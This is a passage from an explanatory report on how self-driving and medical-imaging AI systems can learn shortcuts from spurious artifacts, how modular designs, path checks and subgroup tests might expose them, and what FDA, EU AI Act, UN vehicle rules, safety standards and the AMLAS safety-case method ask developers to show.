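--> embeddings -+--> decoder --> path --> check
cameras --> vision-language model --> scene signals -----+
```

The *embeddings* are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training rather than from an engineer. People can read the objects and other structured outputs, such as road elements, and Waymo uses these outputs for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. The vision-language model handles rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate validation layer checks.

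Waymo trains these components together, so error signals pass from the decoder back to the encoders. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system and that such a system can have modules. According to the article, the companies' designs differ less than their marketing suggests. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the article reports finding no detailed explanation of it.

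Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing. Thirumalai's statement is evidence of what an experienced company chose, but not of whether the systems it rejected relied on artifacts.

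*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), by General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, describes a similar design at the company. Shared encoders produce embeddings, which perception decoders turn into readable object tracks and maps. The component that generates the car's path receives both the embeddings and the readable outputs. "Guardrails" then apply limits based on physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal says that this design makes behaviour easier to explain and errors easier to trace than in a purely end-to-end system, but the article gives no measurements to support this.

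#### Mobileye's argument

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives a statistical reason for dividing the task. Its leaders, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, write a model's total error as

total error = approximation error + generalisation error.

The *approximation error*, or bias, comes from restrictions that prevent the model from fully representing reality. The *generalisation error*, or variance, comes from fitting the training examples too closely. A planner that receives only a structured description of the road and its users loses some information, which increases the bias. But it also has fewer wrong rules it can learn, which reduces the variance and the amount of data it needs.

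Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that data alone can eliminate the remaining errors. They imagine 1,000 rare situations that each cause a failure once in a billion hours of driving, or one every million hours combined. To reach Mobileye's target of one failure in 10 million hours, engineers would have to fix 900 of them. With a million cars each driving an hour a day, failures would at first occur about once a day, and they estimate that the work would take around three years.

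That estimate is too low for the article's example. Failures become rarer as engineers fix them, so when half the situations remain, a new one turns up only every two days. Finding and fixing 900 would take about 6.3 years on average, even if every repair worked immediately and caused no new problems. The article acknowledges that its assumed list of rare situations is only an illustration, and the real list might be easier or harder to work through.

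The argument about variance also covers only part of the problem, because shortcuts, unlike ordinary overfitting, can work very well on new cases of the same kind as the training data. Restricting the planner's input to a description of the road excludes artifacts that the description omits, but the planner can still learn shortcuts based on the car's speed if it receives that too.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye also suggest adding a subsystem that skips the structured description, which would recover some of the information the description loses. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, along with overlapping sensors and algorithms, and safety rules that the system doesn't have to learn.

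#### Named objects as a training aid

An end-to-end network can also learn to detect objects without using the list of detected objects to drive. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of an unusual farm vehicle. A network will see many more of these at the roadside than directly ahead, where they affect the driving. If it also has to label every vehicle, it can learn from the ones at the roadside.

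Recent experiments suggest that such training improves planning scores. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that one planner scored 83.6 when it also learned perception tasks and 82.6 when it didn't. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used perception modules as teachers during training. This improved all six planners they tried, one of them by 1.4 points, and the planners didn't need the modules when driving. One of the methods trains the network to remove parts of the background that are irrelevant to driving. This might also remove some artifacts, but the scores can't show whether it did.

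### Information that bypasses the object list

Understanding AI points out that engineers can test Waymo's sensor module separately by checking whether it finds every object in a scene. This is an advantage because missing a pedestrian is a fault regardless of what the car does next. But even if the module detects every object correctly, that doesn't show that the rest of the system used the information.

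In Waymo's and GM's designs, the path-generating component receives embeddings as well as the readable list of objects, so the list doesn't limit how much an artifact can affect the path. The embeddings can hold enough information to identify a street, a camera or the weather. Training the parts together could reward encoding this information, as joint training rewarded leakage in the arthritis models.

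Suppose that a planner calculates how hard to brake as

braking = 0.1 × P + 0.9 × E,

where P is 1 if the object list contains a pedestrian ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and E is a value from the embeddings. If E is high whenever the car approaches a school, the planner will brake near schools whether or not anyone is there. On an ordinary street with a pedestrian ahead, P may be 1 and E close to 0, so the car will hardly brake. The perception module would pass its test in both places.

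Engineers could look for this by deleting the pedestrian from the object list and leaving the embeddings unchanged. If the path stays the same, the planner isn't relying on that entry, but it may still be responding to the pedestrian, because the embeddings can also represent people. The engineers would then need to remove the pedestrian from the sensor data and, separately, change the surroundings to see which affects the path. Neither Waymo nor GM reports such a test in its account of its design.

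The readable list is useful for audits even when the planner doesn't depend on it completely. Guo and colleagues' CADET, for example, needs the list to determine which objects should matter.

### Checks on the planned path

A self-driving system can check the final path without information about why the planner chose it. Waymo says its validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. GM's guardrails also act directly on the path.

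A separate check on the planner's paths can greatly reduce the harm from a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut produces a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles, and the check stops 99 out of 100 of these. The car then follows a dangerous path only once every million miles. But the planner still has the shortcut. If the shortcut fails ten times as often in a new city and the check works equally well there, the car will follow a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles.

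Many effects of a shortcut would also pass such a check. For example, a car that slows slightly at every mailbox may still follow a legal, collision-free path each time. Blocked paths are more informative, because engineers can collect them and look for something they have in common. They would still need to edit the suspected cause to confirm it.

A check also depends on accurate information. In Tempe, a check that used the system's own predictions would have approved the car's path until shortly before the crash, because the system predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's way. Uber's modified Volvo came with an emergency braking system that ran on separate software and could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the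 impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the benefit, but it shows how much a separate check might have helped.

Waymo describes its validation layer as separate, independent and based on AI. The layer could still make the same mistakes as the system it checks, especially if both receive the same list of objects. Any learned models in the layer can also learn shortcuts of their own.

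### Crash records and the missing comparison

Waymo says that over more than 100 million miles, its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This figure measures the safety of the whole service, including its sensors, maps and checks. It can't show which features the planner uses, because a car may avoid crashes even if its planner relies on shortcuts, as long as they rarely fail or the validation layer catches the errors.

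Comparing companies has the same problem. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite public data suggesting that a 2024 version of Tesla's system needed a critical intervention about every 300 miles, and they point to Waymo as proof that an engineered system can be safe. But Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, so comparing it with Tesla doesn't isolate the effect of dividing a system into modules.

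We found no public comparison that measures whether modular driving systems rely less on artifacts than end-to-end ones. Kapse reports a lack of studies directly comparing the two designs, even on broader qualities such as robustness. His method for choosing between them fully or partly matched the designs of seven out of ten existing systems, but this doesn't show what those systems had learned. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) changes the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users in a controlled way, which could help expose artifacts, but it tests only end-to-end models.

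Researchers could make the comparison by planting an artifact, as SpurBreast did with breast scans. They might add a roadside sign to recordings wherever the driver is about to brake, then train a modular system and an end-to-end one on the same data. In closed-loop tests, they would place the sign where there is no reason to brake and remove it from places where the car should brake. They could also test a version of the modular system whose planner receives embeddings as well as the object list, to measure how much of any protection against the artifact is lost when information can bypass the list.

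## What regulators and standards ask developers to show

Regulators ask developers for test results and for descriptions of the data and software. They seldom ask directly which features a model has learned, and only some of the evidence they request would reveal a shortcut.

### US guidance on medical AI

Companies generally need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell diagnostic software. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what an application should contain if the product uses AI. FDA labels the draft "not for implementation", and the final version won't be binding either, because the agency uses "should" for things it suggests but doesn't require. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is a top priority for the fiscal year that began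 in October.

In its draft, the FDA warns that a model may learn features that are unique to certain scanners or clinics and have little to do with the patient's condition. For example, if photographs of melanoma include a ruler, a model may seem accurate because it has learned to detect rulers. The FDA adds that such links are particularly hard to find when the test data contain them too.

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from clinical sites that supplied no development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. It also recommends that developers plan in advance to report results by age, sex, race, clinical site, equipment and other possible confounding factors. It doesn't expect enough cases in each subgroup for a statistically conclusive result, unless the developer makes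 a specific claim about that subgroup.

These recommendations would probably have revealed the problem with the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied, because its AUC was much lower within each hospital than on the pooled data. A network that relies on chest drains could go undetected unless the company recognised drains as a confounding factor and labelled them.

The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before the diagnostic model receives them. In its example, two skin-disease products use the same model, and the one that rejects more images may seem more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult ones. Such rejections could also make an external test misleading. If a new hospital supplies 200 images, the software rejects 60 that look unfamiliar, and the model gets 126 of the other 140 right, the reported accuracy is 90%. The FDA recommends also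 calculating the worst case, which counts every rejected image as an error. In this example, the worst-case accuracy is 63%.

The draft's advice on validation doesn't include a dedicated test for shortcuts, such as swapping hospital markers between images. Its advice on measuring repeatability does, however, mention that small changes in an image's position, brightness or noise may affect a model's output. The draft also warns that tools for explaining a model's answers can seriously mislead users, and recommends testing these tools too.

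A shortcut may fail long after a product goes on sale, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. The FDA recommends that companies monitor performance and watch for changes in patients and images. But it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in applications for devices similar to one already on the market.

### Binding US rules for some radiology software

The FDA also sets binding rules for particular types of device. One rule, published in June 2026, covers software that takes measurements from medical images and that the manufacturer plans to update in ways agreed in advance. It appears in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, as *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*.

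The test data for such software must be independent of the development data. They must also contain enough cases to estimate performance, with confidence intervals, in important subgroups, including those defined by "clinically relevant confounders" and by how the images were made. This subgroup requirement is stricter than the draft guidance, which accepts less precise results for most subgroups.

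eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* has almost the same wording on subgroups but doesn't explicitly require independent test data. A rule for software that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first, published by GovInfo, also requires results for these subgroups.

None of these passages defines a "clinically relevant" confounder. The cancer rule gives imaging equipment as an example, which would cover many differences between hospitals. A ruler or a metal token has no clinical meaning, so a company might not think to include it, even though it could strongly affect the model.

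### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties for medical devices don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2027 until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices now begin on 2 August 2028.

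The European Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the EU's Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, says a separate revision of the EU's medical device law could still change how the two sets of rules apply together.

Articles 10 and 15 of the Act apply most directly to shortcuts. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the product's purpose, and to reflect the setting in which people will use it. It also requires developers to look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take steps to prevent them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

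Neither article mentions shortcuts or spurious correlations. A model that misses untreated patients because it relies on chest drains clearly affects health, so a regulator could reasonably treat this as a bias that the developer should have found. But the Act doesn't specify how to look for it. It defines test data as data for an "independent evaluation", without requiring them to come from another hospital. Developers must document accuracy for specific groups of people, but that need not include comparing images with and without a marker.

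| | Independent test data | Subgroup results | Search for shortcuts | Individual models or components | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Yes, generally from other sites | People, sites and equipment | Discusses confounders but has no dedicated test | Description of each model | No |
| US rule of June 2026 | Yes | Confounders and how images were made | No dedicated test | Description of each major component | Yes, for one type of software |
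| EU AI Act | Yes, but not necessarily from other sites | Groups of people | Biases only | Description of how components fit together | From August 2028 for medical devices |

None of the three specifically requires separate test results for each model inside a product. A company could meet the description requirement with a diagram of a lung module and a diagnosis module, without showing that either module does its stated job.

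### Rules and standards for driving

The AI Act's data and robustness duties don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle laws. The main international development is a set of UN rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them on June 24, 2026.

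The rules require manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a draft of the rules took this approach instead of setting a single performance score that every vehicle must reach.

Two UN texts differ in legal force. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists one as UN Regulation No. 185. Such regulations bind the countries that apply them, after a six-month period in which countries can object. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries that vote for it must consider adopting into their own law. The United States takes part only in the arrangement for Global Technical Regulations.

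GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, manage safety throughout the system's life, and report problems after its release. The summary doesn't mention independent data for testing learned models, subgroup results, spurious correlations or evidence about individual modules. The simulation and road tests could still reveal a planner that just continues the car's current motion.

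Two voluntary standards deal with self-driving systems in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in production vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component, which can include the effects of a shortcut. It lists independence and representativeness among the data properties that developers should consider. Developers can apply it to a single module, such as an object detector, because it deals with AI elements within a vehicle.

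UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and an independent assessment of that case. The standard covers the data for training and validating learned models but sets no pass mark for safety. Neither standard prescribes a fixed set of experiments for finding shortcuts, so the developer or the assessor has to ask whether, for example, a planner depends too heavily on ego status.

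### A safety case for "disease, not the hospital"

A medical developer could use a safety case to support the claim "this model detects disease, not the hospital". That claim is too vague to test. A more precise version would be that the model gives the same result for two patients with the same signs of disease, whatever markers, equipment and image processing their hospitals use.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build such an argument for a machine-learning component. The name is short for "Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems", and the method is voluntary. It has six stages:

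1. **Scoping** establishes what the component does and how it could cause harm.
2. **Safety requirements** turn this into specific demands on the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data management** covers the collection and checking of data for training and testing.
4. **Model learning** covers training and the developers' own tests.
5. **Model verification** tests the finished model on data that the developers have not seen.
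6. **Model deployment** covers its integration into the larger system and its use there.

AMLAS has no stage dedicated to shortcuts. The developers would need to include independence from the hospital among the safety requirements, because the later stages check the model against those requirements. They could then divide the main claim into smaller ones and assign each piece of evidence to a stage:

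| Claim | Evidence | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| The test data can reveal reliance on the hospital | Disease rates at each hospital, and a classifier that tries to identify the hospital from the image | Data management |
| The model works at hospitals that supplied no training data | External test | Model verification |
| It works within each hospital, and with or without each suspected artifact | Subgroup tests | Model verification |
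| Changing only the hospital's marks doesn't change the verdict | Counterfactual edits, with harmless edits of the same size for comparison | Model verification |
| Changing the signs of disease does change the verdict | Edits to the diseased area, or another patient's image | Model verification |
| The list of suspected artifacts has no serious gaps | Review of errors and of unusual groups of internal activations | Model learning |
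| The model still works after equipment or patients change | Monitoring by hospital and scanner | Model deployment |

Developers must show both that a model's verdict doesn't change when someone swaps a marker and that the model responds to disease. A model that calls every patient healthy would pass the first test without detecting any disease.

The argument also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Suppose the requirement is that swapping a marker changes the verdict in less than 1% of images. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* randomly chosen images would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the developers would need 299 swaps without a change to support the claim with 95% confidence. Ten swaps without a change would rule out only rates above about 26%.

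The weakest part of the safety case is the claim that the list of artifacts has no serious gaps, because the search may have missed an artifact that nobody recognised. The safety case should state this doubt and explain how monitoring would detect a failure, for example by comparing the model's outputs with later diagnoses at each hospital.

#### Adding a claim about one module

Suppose the system is the earlier pneumonia detector, whose diagnosis module receives only the lung module's six zone reports. AMLAS deals with individual components, so the developers could go through its stages once for each module. They would then make four claims:

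- The lung module reports the zones correctly at every type of hospital, and swapping a marker doesn't change its reports.
- The diagnosis module receives nothing except the six reports.
- The diagnosis module gives the right verdict for those reports, including reports with the lung module's typical mistakes.
- The complete system works at hospitals that supplied no training data.

The first two claims make one part of the argument stronger than it could be for an end-to-end model. If a marker changes none of the six reports, it can't change the verdict, whatever the diagnosis module has learned. The developers could replace the diagnosis module without repeating the marker swaps, though they would still have to test the new system as a whole.

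This reasoning fails if the diagnosis module also receives other information, as the planner in some driving systems receives embeddings. The developers would then have to test how the marker affects the diagnosis itself.

### How often researchers test for shortcuts

Most published research provides little of this evidence. A scoping review, which maps the research on a topic, covered 173 papers on medical imaging from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. It sorted their methods into ways to detect shortcuts and ways to reduce them. It concluded that, despite progress on both, most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

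The reviewers were looking for methods that deal with shortcuts, so their selection can't show how common tests for shortcuts are in medical imaging as a whole. The numbers also don't mean that 37 out of 173 studies tested for shortcuts. There seems to be no newer count to show whether practice has improved since 2024.

The review also covers research papers, not products on sale, and companies may run tests that they don't publish. Buyers of software covered by the US rule of June 2026 can check at least part of this evidence, because the labelling must summarise the software's results by relevant confounders.
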